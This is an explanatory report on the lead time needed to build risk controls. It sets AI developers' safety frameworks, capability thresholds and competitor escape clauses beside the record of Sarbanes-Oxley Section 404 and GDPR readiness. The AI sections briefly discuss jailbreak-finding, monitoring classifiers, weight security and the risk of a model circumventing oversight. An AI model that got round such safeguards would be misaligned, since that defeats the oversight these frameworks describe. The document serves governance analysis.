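# How long organisations need to put new risk controls in place, and what that means for AI safety commitments

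## What AI developers promise, and why preparation time matters

Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published pledges about dangerous capabilities. In a typical pledge, the developer names an ability that a future model might have, such as guiding a novice through the production of a biological weapon, and promises to have matching protections in place when a model has it. The stated level of ability is called a capability threshold. The protections, called safeguards, are filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of what users and models do, and security around the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

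Because safeguards take time to build, a developer that wants to keep its pledge must either start early enough to finish them before a model reaches the threshold, or stop work until they are ready. If it does neither, it has to break the pledge or change it. In 2026, OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, and Anthropic rewrote its policy so that its promise to wait applies only under certain conditions.

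### Lead time, warning time and the shortfall

A risk control is a rule, process or technical measure that makes a specified harm less likely or less severe. A safeguard is a risk control applied to an AI model. A control's lead time runs from the start of serious work on it to the point where it works reliably. When lawmakers impose a control, they usually set a notice period, the time between adopting the requirement and enforcing it. The lead time depends on how hard the work is and how many people do it, so a control may work reliably long before the official deadline or only years after it.

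An AI developer's own pledge comes with no notice period. The developer has only its warning time, meaning the time between the start of serious preparation and the moment a model reaches the threshold. If the lead time is longer, the difference is the shortfall:

shortfall = lead time − warning time (when positive)

The shortfall is how long the developer would have to hold back a model to keep its pledge. Suppose a monitoring system takes 18 months to build. If the developer starts work 12 months before a model reaches the threshold, the shortfall is six months. If it starts only when a test shows that the model has reached the threshold, its warning time is zero and the shortfall is 18 months. Early signs of danger do not help unless the developer acts on them, because warning time is measured from when work starts. A developer that sees a threshold coming two years ahead and does nothing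 for 18 months has six months of warning time.

Measuring a lead time means knowing when it ended, and public records often blur four different dates:

- Announced: the organisation tells the public that the control will exist.
- Installed: staff have built it and switched it on.
- Working: it does its job reliably, including against people who try to get round it.
- Verified: someone has gathered evidence that it works, ideally someone outside the organisation.

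Lead time ends at the third date. Outsiders usually learn the first and the last, and have to infer what happened in between.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant to protect against misuse and theft of a model's weights. Many of the security measures in the plan were already in place, but Anthropic's teams were still building the four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers as they pass), slower and deeper monitoring, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). The company called its description of these layers non-binding. The plan's publication date therefore can't be treated as the date when all the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

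Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives more precise dates for a later project. On 19 February 2026, the company set itself the goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September, counted the goal as complete on 6 October and announced this on 19 October. That is about seven and a half months from goal to completion, nearly three months ahead of target. The figure is only a rough guide to lead time, since serious work may have begun before February and the system may have been effective before October. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

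### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky described the logic of these if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He had worked on the first such policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place. It also promises to delay deployment, development or both, if needed, so that the mitigations are ready in time. Without this second promise, the developer is only forecasting that the mitigations will be ready before the capability arrives.

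Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests this might mean more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer should not deploy it unless a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and should not even store it unless terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

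The rule on storage applies as soon as a training run produces weights, so developers need to have security ready before the model is finished. Karnofsky accepts this, and writes that the commitment probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before a model reaches the threshold.

Karnofsky saw planning as one of the main benefits. A company that expects the dangerous capability in N years can work backwards and staff its safety teams to be ready by then. He quoted Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to increase hiring sharply to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 measures in time. But this planning requires an estimate of the lead time, and for some safeguards nobody had one. Karnofsky described reliable refusal of harmful requests as an open research problem, with no guarantee of a solution within any particular time. Where a safeguard depends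 on an unsolved problem, the shortfall has no known upper limit, so a developer that sincerely promises to delay is committing to a wait of unknown length.

Warning time is also uncertain. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests that left a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the number and reported that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. In the same revision, it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. Better tests probably help, but a capability that appears just after one round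 can go unnoticed for longer.

A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell when a threshold was crossed, even afterwards. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the automation of AI research. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts from the company's stock-market filings that Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. An external review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold by the 15th of that month. Anthropic's report had put the acceleration at less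 than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted figures, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". Still, the plausible dates are almost four months apart, which is about a third of the lead time for a safeguard that takes a year to build.

### What a safety framework has to settle

A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out its thresholds, its safeguards and its way of deciding. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to write their own, and four more have joined them. METR compared the twelve frameworks then in existence in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements:

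- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards at deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- testing that draws out a model's full abilities
- a schedule for that testing
- accountability
- a procedure for updating the policy

An estimate of how long any safeguard takes to build is not among them.

The delay clauses also vary between companies. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have both, and Cohere's has neither. The count for Anthropic refers to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

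To judge whether a developer can keep such a framework on schedule, we need to know what must be in place and when, who decides, and what happens if the safeguards are not ready.

Developers have moved from listing specific controls to describing the result they want. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and Anthropic explains there that it found fixed lists too rigid for future models. This approach is reasonable when nobody knows yet which controls will work, but it makes scheduling harder. It is harder to estimate how long it will take to make a convincing safety argument than to install a list of twenty security measures, because the standard of proof may change as models improve.

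When a safeguard is due matters just as much, since the deadline can fall during training, before staff start using the model, or before public release. For models at its High capability level, OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment and suitable security controls during development. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. If a commitment applies only at release, the developer can make up part of any shortfall in preparation time during the weeks of testing between the end of training and the launch. It doesn't have those extra weeks if the commitment applies during training.

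OpenAI has been moving its deadlines earlier. It designated its first Critical model, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). Later that month, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

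Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. Staff may therefore have been using the model for weeks before the analysis appears.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve it when the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*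 (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At both companies, the executives responsible for the launch date also judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

The table compares the three best-known frameworks. It uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's, which took effect in July 2026 and which the company still listed as current on 2 December 2026. It uses version 2 of OpenAI's, from April 2025, which the company said in August 2026 it would revise. The detailed wording for Google DeepMind comes from Karnofsky's quotations and descriptions of its 2024 framework. METR's survey covers version 3.0 of that framework, which still has conditions for halting both deployment and development.

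| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be in place | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse; for automated AI research, a list of planned security, logging and testing projects | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, plus security controls | Security and deployment mitigations for models at a "Critical Capability Level" |
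| At which moment | ASL-3 protections continuously; no fixed stage for the planned projects | High: before release, with security during development. Critical: during development as well | Security before a model reaches the level; deployment mitigations before release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also board and trust | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | The company, case by case |
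| If not ready | Promises delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | No release at High; conditions for halting development | Puts deployment or development on hold, or adds protocols such as earlier warning tests |

### Escape clauses tied to competitors

The largest difference between the three developers is in Anthropic's entry on delay. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

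Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. Anthropic does not promise to delay if several developers are close together and at least one is careless, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in situations beyond the two it names. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

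Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky similarly suggested in 2024 that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause in case someone outside the commitment was close to building a more capable model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite, he added that Anthropic had always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

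In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

The argument has force, since a pause by one company does little good if another releases the same capability to the public a month later. It is weaker for some safeguards, such as those against the theft of model weights, because a thief who steals a developer's weights gets that developer's model regardless of what its rivals do. A competitor clause also undermines the planning that Karnofsky hoped for. A company has a strong reason to start early if it will certainly have to wait when its safeguards are late, but that reason shrinks if it can expect competition to release it from waiting.

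### What the law requires

Published frameworks began as voluntary documents, and some now have legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. New York has passed a law in the same field, the RAISE Act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, names both laws, along with the EU AI Act, as regulation that builds on the companies' frameworks. Developers can sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. This should help with warning time, because developers have to describe the next threshold before crossing it.

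None of the three sets a calendar date by which a particular safeguard must work. California's duty to comply comes closest to a deadline, but what it requires depends on what the developer chose to write.

It also matters which document contains a promise. Anthropic handles statutory requirements in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules, and explained that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. The processes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to externally deployed models, and to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A promise about safeguards during training may therefore be in a document that no regulator enforces.

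## Sarbanes-Oxley: how long companies took to build financial reporting controls

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Unlike the AI laws, it led to fixed dates by which companies had to report whether their controls against accounting errors and fraud worked. A simple example of such a control is a rule that the employee who approves an invoice cannot also pay it. Most large companies had about a year and a half to prepare once the detailed rules were out. Small companies got repeated extensions, and seven years after the rules appeared Congress excused them from having an auditor check the controls.

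### What Section 404 requires

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's management to assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting are effective, and to publish the result in the annual report. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to verify that assessment by testing the controls, and to report its findings in what is called an attestation.

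The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set the details in June 2003 in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure*. Management must name the framework it used to judge the controls and assess them as they stood at the end of the financial year. The SEC issued extensions under the same title in February 2004 and March 2005.

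Management cannot call the controls effective if it finds even one material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. But it can still comply with Section 404 by reporting the weakness. Companies therefore had to report on their controls by the deadlines, even if the controls did not work yet.

US law already required companies to keep internal accounting controls. In a Federal Register notice (2006), the SEC attributed part of the first-year cost to "deferred maintenance", such as documenting and repairing controls. The lead times here are mostly for bringing existing controls up to a standard that someone else could check.

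### The work, from scoping to audit

A company begins by scoping, which means deciding which accounts, offices and computer systems could produce an error large enough to mislead investors, and which controls should catch it. If managers set the scope too wide, they spend months on controls that hardly matter. In the first years they had little help with scoping. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2006 that managers had largely followed the standard written for auditors, because they had no equally detailed guidance of their own.

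Staff then document who carries out each control, how often, and what evidence it leaves. They compare the documented controls with a recognised framework, such as the one published by COSO, a committee sponsored by accounting and auditing associations. COSO's guidance for small companies sets out 20 principles under five components of internal control.

Staff first test whether a control would catch an error if people followed it, and then whether people do follow it, usually by examining a sample of past transactions. If a control fails, they repair it and test it again. Retesting is hard to speed up because the repaired control has to run for a while first. A monthly check repaired at the start of October will have run three times by 31 December, and a quarterly check only once.

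Finally, the auditor tests the controls independently. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), this includes controls that an auditor would not ordinarily test when checking only the financial statements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to oversee auditors, had to write a standard for this work while companies were already preparing.

### The deadlines

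The SEC set different dates for companies of different sizes, measured by public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. In the table, "large" means a float of at least $75 million and "small" means less. About 44 percent of the US companies that filed regular reports with the SEC in 2006 were small. Each date applies to a company's first financial year ending on or after that day.

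| Decision | Companies | New starting date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | Large | 15 June 2004 | Companies needed substantial time and resources; the PCAOB needed time to set an audit standard |
| June 2003 | Small and foreign | 15 April 2005 | Same |
| February 2004 | Large | 15 November 2004 | Audit standard not yet final |
| February 2004 | Small and foreign | 15 July 2005 | Same |
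| November 2004 | Large, with a float under $700 million | Up to 45 more days to file the first reports | To keep the rest of the annual report on time |
| March 2005 | Small and foreign | 15 July 2006 | COSO guidance for small companies unfinished; European companies changing accounting standards |
| September 2005 | Small | 15 July 2007 | COSO guidance still unfinished |
| August 2006 | Foreign, with a float of $75–700 million | Attestation: 15 July 2007 | To let them begin with management's report alone |
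| December 2006 | Small | Management's report: 15 December 2007. Attestation: 15 December 2008 | SEC guidance for managers and a revised audit standard still to come; to spread the costs |
| June 2008 | Small | Attestation: 15 December 2009 | Audit guidance for small companies and a cost study still to come |
| October 2009 | Small | Attestation: 15 June 2010 | Cost study appeared too close to the deadline; many companies might not have prepared |
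| July 2010 | Small | No attestation | Congress made the exemption permanent |

Because the rule applied to whole financial years, a delay of a few months could give some companies an extra year to prepare while leaving others with no extra time. A large company whose year ended on 31 December had to report on 2004 under both the original and revised dates. It had almost 19 months from the SEC's rule, or 29 months from the Act. The law firm Perkins Coie pointed out in *SEC extends dates for implementation of Sarbanes-Oxley* that the February 2004 extension gave an extra year to large companies whose financial years ended between mid-June and mid-November.

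The same happened with small companies. In December 2006, the SEC delayed their management's report by five months, but estimated that fewer than 15 percent of them would benefit. The six-month delay it granted in October 2009, by contrast, moved a calendar-year company's first attestation from 2009 to 2010.

The February 2004 extension followed a request from Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Cardinal Health, Costco and WD-40. In January they had told the SEC that companies and auditors could hardly prepare properly for a financial year that was nearly over when the standard was still unfinished. The PCAOB had proposed the standard in October 2003 and received almost 200 comment letters. The standard became final in June 2004, only five months before the new starting date and about six months before the end of the calendar year.

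Even so, the SEC eased its deadlines twice in the last weeks. On 17 November 2004 it delayed by a year a separate plan to shorten filing deadlines, so that large companies and their auditors could concentrate on Section 404 (SEC, 2004). On 30 November it gave companies with a float under $700 million another 45 days to file their first control reports, according to Mondaq's *SEC postpones deadline for filing internal control reports for some issuers*. This suggests that the schedule was tight for medium-sized companies, but we can't tell from it whether repairs, paperwork or a shortage of auditors' time held them up.

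### What the first year cost

The SEC's staff expected the work to be modest. In 2003 they forecast that companies would spend an average of 383 hours on the rule in the first year, or about ten weeks of one person's time, according to Investment Executive's *SEC initiates financial reporting mandate*. The GAO reported that the SEC's estimate for all companies was roughly 3.8 million hours of staff time and $481 million for outside professionals.

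The SEC's estimate of 383 hours was almost certainly too low for companies of any size. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with a single location spent an average of about $700,000 a year on internal compliance costs. If that covered only 383 hours of work, each hour would have cost more than $1,800. The comparison is rough because Protiviti's respondents were not a representative sample, they answered twenty years later, and the SEC's average included many very small companies. But these differences don't seem large enough to explain the gap.

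Auditors' fees show the first year more clearly, because companies disclose them. One study that GAO reviewed covered companies that became subject to attestation between 2004 and 2007. Their audit fees rose by more than 50 percent in the year they became subject to it, while fees at companies already subject to it rose by about 8 percent. In 2011 SEC staff found that audit fees rose steeply when Section 404 took effect, and that there was a statistically significant fall in compliance costs after the PCAOB simplified its standard in 2007.

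GAO's newer figures also show companies preparing early. Using a sample of 98 companies, GAO examined how audit fees changed between 2019 and 2023 when a company lost its exemption. The median increase was $80,000 in the year before the change, $219,000 (13 percent) in the year of the change and $47,000 in the year after. Audit committee members and others told GAO that some companies pay their auditor to assess the controls in advance. The sample does not represent all US companies, and these companies already had to assess their own controls each year. Still, it suggests that adding outside verification to an existing assessment takes about two years of extra work, most of it in the second year.

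Hours and fees don't show when the controls began to work, and annual reports give only a rough measure of how long repairs took. If a company reports a material weakness at the end of one year and none at the end of the next, the repair could have taken two months or eleven. Companies must also disclose significant changes to their controls each quarter, which narrows the range, but a control may not be working yet when the change is disclosed.

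An auditor's attestation can be wrong too. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given 34 percent of them an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66 percent had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. The study covered only companies that had to correct their accounts, so it does not give the error rate for all attestations. Still, it means a company's first clean attestation is weak evidence of when its lead time ended.

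### How long a newly public company gets

A company that goes public has to meet many new requirements at once. Until December 2006, the SEC's rules would have required it to comply with Section 404 at the end of that same financial year. The SEC then postponed compliance until the second annual report, which gave each company at least one annual reporting period to prepare.

The SEC's rule for newly listed companies is the closest thing in the Sarbanes-Oxley record to an official estimate of lead time. It exempts a company's first annual report from the assessment of controls, but not its second. A company with a calendar financial year that listed in June 2007 would have about 18 months before the date on which management must assess its controls, at the end of 2008. One that listed in December 2007 would have about 12 months. Of the 22 letters the SEC received on the proposal, most supported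 it and two objected. A few asked for more time, including one from Core-Mark, a distributor, which wanted the exemption to cover the first two annual reports.

The SEC called the transition period an appropriate balance between effective controls and the cost of entering the market. It did not base the period on measurements of how long companies took to build controls. A company can also start work before it lists, so the full lead time may be longer than the transition period.

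Congress later allowed much more time for the attestation. Since 2012, "emerging growth companies", which must currently have annual revenue below $1.235 billion and meet other conditions, have been exempt for up to five years after listing. In May 2026, the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposed exempting every newly public company, however large, for at least five years. After that, only companies with a float of $2 billion or more in two consecutive years would need an attestation. Management would still have to assess the controls. The plan was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

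The SEC argues that companies need ample time to prepare and hire advisers, but it also wants to encourage more companies to go public. The second aim better explains the length of the exemption, and the SEC itself asked commenters whether 24 months would be more appropriate. George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a comment letter that the proposal would exempt companies that already comply. Georgiev (2026) gives the example of GE Vernova, an energy company that separated from General Electric and has a public float of $144 billion. Its auditor already reports on its controls, yet it would become exempt because it has not been filing its own reports for five years. By his count, the proposal would reduce the number of companies that need an attestation by about 1,600, or 58 percent.

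A similar dispute concerns internal audit, the department that checks a company's controls from within. *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Institute of Internal Auditors asked the SEC to reject a plan that would give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department.

### Why the small-company deadline kept moving

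The SEC usually explained the delays by saying that guidance was late, and the dates support this for management's report. In March 2005 COSO planned to publish its guidance for small companies that summer, but it did not publish it until July 2006. The SEC issued its own guidance for managers in June 2007 and kept to its December 2007 starting date for the report. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told a House committee that he opposed delaying management's report any further, according to Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox 404 costs will go down but no more delays*.

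Late guidance explains the attestation delays less well. The SEC approved the simplified audit standard in July 2007, and the PCAOB's staff published advice for auditors of small companies in January 2009. The SEC's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2009) stated that all the necessary steps were complete, but postponed the attestation again. The SEC had published its cost study on 2 October and was concerned that many small companies had not prepared while they waited for it.

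Those companies had some reason to wait, since the SEC had already moved the date five times. As early as March 2005, it had warned small companies not to treat the extension as a reason to slow down. In 2006 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, opposed the longer delay to attestation, citing anecdotal evidence that small companies had not used the earlier extensions.

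Perhaps small companies did need longer. They have fewer employees to divide duties among, and many had little experience of formal control frameworks. They also paid more for audits relative to their size. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley takes toll on smaller firms* reported GAO's 2006 figures, which put median audit fees at $1.14 per $100 of revenue for companies worth $75 million or less and 13 cents for those worth over $1 billion. But the small companies' fees can't be the price of complying with Section 404, because no small company had to comply yet.

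The $75 million line offers a better test. Companies just above it had to produce both management's report and an attestation for financial years ending from November 2004, while companies just below it were still waiting for their first attestation in 2010. A company with a float of $70 million is unlikely to have needed over five years more than one with a float of $80 million to do much the same work. Claims Journal's *Mid-size Companies Should Comply with Sarbanes-Oxley* (2011) reported that SEC staff studied companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million and found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection. The companies above the line may have spent heavily to comply quickly, but they show that the work could be done much sooner.

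The remaining explanation is political pressure, which clearly played some part. Of the 36 letters the SEC received on its 2006 extension, 35 supported it. Small companies complained for years that the rule was too burdensome, and Congress exempted them in July 2010, before any company with a calendar financial year had to file under the last deadline. But we can't tell from the letters whether a company needed more time or hoped to avoid ever paying for an attestation, because it would have written much the same letter in either case.

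To separate these explanations, we would need to know when each small company began serious work, which Section 404 does not require companies to disclose. The seven years between the SEC's rule and the exemption therefore measure how much notice small companies had, and we can't treat them as the time the work took. The figure for large companies is firmer. Those with calendar financial years had almost 19 months to assess controls that mostly existed already and have an auditor check them, and some needed another 45 days to report the result.

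## GDPR: what two years of notice achieved

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on how organisations handle personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The European Parliament approved it on 14 April 2016, and authorities could enforce it from 25 May 2018, which gave organisations just over 25 months' notice. Those that fail to comply face fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU never moved the enforcement date, whereas the SEC moved its deadline for small companies.

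### What organisations had to build

Many of the GDPR's rules were not new. In Germany, about 90 percent of them already applied under national law, but many companies ignored them because the maximum fine was €300,000 and the authorities rarely pursued violations. Like the American companies that had neglected their accounting controls, these companies had to catch up on old requirements as well as meet new ones.

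An organisation that handles personal data now needed, among other things:

- an inventory of the data it holds and what it uses them for
- proof of consent, where it relies on consent, with a separate agreement for each purpose
- a way to give people a copy of their data, or delete the data, normally within a month of a request
- a way to report a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of discovering it
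- contracts that bind the outside firms that process data for it

A company can write a breach procedure or a new contract without knowing where all its data are, but it can't delete a customer's data until it has found them. A retailer's customer might appear in the order system, a mailing list, call-centre notes, a delivery firm's files and an old database from a competitor the retailer bought. Before staff can write a deletion procedure that works, they have to find out which systems hold personal data, work out how to recognise the same person in each, and check which records the law requires them to keep. A late data inventory therefore delays both deletion and customers' access to their data.

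*Organisational Readiness for the European Union General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* shows that organisations were much readier for some of these tasks than for others at the start. For the report, AvePoint, a software company, and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, surveyed 223 mostly multinational organisations between May and September 2016. More than 75 percent had an internal procedure for reporting breaches, largely because other laws already required one. Only 27 percent had an up-to-date inventory of the kind the GDPR required, and a fifth had no inventory at all.

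Finding the data was still the main difficulty two years later. Data discovery and mapping was the challenge respondents named most often (59 percent) in *GDPR* (2018), a survey by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists. In IBM's *The end of the beginning*, it tied for the top struggle with following the law's general principles on data processing.

Many companies had installed breach procedures without being sure that they worked, so the procedures may have been less reliable than their number suggests. In the Ponemon Institute's *The Race to GDPR* (2018), a survey for the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, only 28 percent of respondents were highly confident of complying with the breach-reporting rules. The institute repeated the survey a year after the deadline and added companies in China and Japan. This time, 18 percent were highly confident of notifying the regulators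 within 72 hours, although nearly half had already had at least one reportable breach, according to New England Biz Law Update (2019).

### What the readiness surveys counted

In the last months before the deadline, consultancies, software companies and law firms published many surveys of how many organisations would be ready. MarTech's *Are most companies ready for GDPR?* (2018) compared four surveys from one week in April, whose forecasts ranged from 40 to 98 percent. The survey with the 95 percent forecast covered only 34 companies.

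Even the larger surveys disagree, with figures ranging from 15 percent in both Deloitte's *The time is now* and Capgemini's *Seizing the GDPR Advantage* (2018) to 52 percent in the Ponemon Institute's survey. The table also includes surveys by BSI, the British standards body, from Computer Weekly's *Most organisations unprepared for GDPR, survey finds* (2018), and by the software company SAS, from Software Magazine's *SAS Releases Survey on GDPR* (2018).

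| Survey and sponsor | Sample | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AvePoint, with a think tank | 223 organisations | May–September 2016 | How ready do you consider your organisation to be? | Under a third fully or nearly compliant on key points |
| Deloitte, consultancy | Organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Before the deadline | Expected position in May 2018 | 15% fully compliant; 62% in a "defensible position" |
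| IBM, software and consulting | 1,500 executives | February–April 2018 | State of preparations | 36% would be fully compliant by the deadline |
| SAS, software, in Software Magazine | 183 business people | February 2018 | Compliance now, and expected by the deadline | Now: 7%. By the deadline: 46% |
| Ponemon Institute, for a law firm | 1,003 people in the US and EU | Published April 2018 | When do you expect to be in compliance? | 52% by the deadline |
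| Capgemini, consultancy | 1,000 executives | March–April 2018 | (a) How much longer until you are completely ready? (b) How ready are you? | (a) 15% under three months. (b) About half largely or completely compliant |
| ISACA, with the software company TITUS | 3,817 members | 16–23 April 2018 | When will you be 100% compliant? | 29% by the deadline; 31% didn't know |
| BSI, standards body, in Computer Weekly | 1,800 firms | April–May 2018 | How prepared are you? | 5% fully; 33% halfway |

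Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. Capgemini got two figures from the same executives: 15 percent for complete readiness, and about 50 percent when firms that were "largely" compliant also counted. The forecasts in the table for full, complete or 100 percent compliance lie between 15 and 36 percent. The two higher ones, 46 and 52 percent, come from surveys that let respondents decide what compliance meant. SAS described its own 46 percent in two ways, one of which, in *With GDPR deadline fast approaching, less than half ready for audit* (2018), was as people who felt they would be ready for an audit.

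Some figures are also forecasts, while others describe compliance at the time of the survey. SAS's respondents expected compliance to rise from 7 to 46 percent in about three months. BSI's 5 percent describes compliance at the time and is close to SAS's 7 percent, though it looks extreme beside the other results. One of the surveys in MarTech's comparison also found 7 percent in full compliance a month before the deadline.

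Some of the forecasts were made with little confidence. Half of the Ponemon Institute's respondents expected to comply in time, but only 26 percent were highly confident of it, and 47 percent did not know where to begin. Surveys also differ in how they treat respondents who answer "don't know". If we leave them out of ISACA's results, the share expecting full compliance by the deadline rises from 29 to 42 percent.

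Nearly all the sponsors sold help with the GDPR, so alarming results were good for their business. This incentive can't explain much of the spread, since a law firm with GDPR clients paid for the survey with the highest figure in the table. The incentive is clearer in what sponsors chose to publicise. Capgemini used the 15 percent for its press release, *85% of firms struggle to comply with GDPR by deadline*. A year later, to show that firms had been overconfident, it wrote that 78 percent had expected to be prepared. It seems to have counted firms that were behind but hoped to catch up by May.

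### When the work began

Many organisations used only a small part of the notice period. When AvePoint's survey closed in September 2016, between 16 and 23 percent of respondents had planned extra staff, internal budget or outside lawyers for the GDPR, and almost half were still discussing it. About a year before the deadline, 42 percent of 500 IT decision makers at large companies did not regard meeting it as a priority, according to Out-Law News' *GDPR compliance by May 2018 deadline 'not a priority'*. In September 2017, with eight months left, a SAS survey found that 45 percent of organisations had a structured plan.

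In April 2018, ISACA asked respondents when work had begun. Fourteen percent said more than two years ago, 40 percent in the past year, 18 percent in the past six months and 3 percent in the past 30 days. Another 4 percent had not started and 19 percent did not know. The survey had no option for organisations that had started between one and two years earlier, so some of these are probably among the 40 percent. The later dates are clearer, with about a quarter of all respondents having started within the past six months or not at all. In IBM's survey, 18 percent of executives had still not begun when asked between February and April.

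Organisations had some reasons to wait, because regulators' guidance arrived slowly, as it did with Sarbanes-Oxley, and Deloitte's respondents complained that the regulation's text was ambiguous. But a company could start listing its databases without detailed guidance on consent. Deloitte advised organisations to begin with this kind of groundwork, which they would need however regulators settled the open questions. Among its respondents, 89 percent had or planned a formal GDPR programme, but only 45 percent had finished assessing how ready they were.

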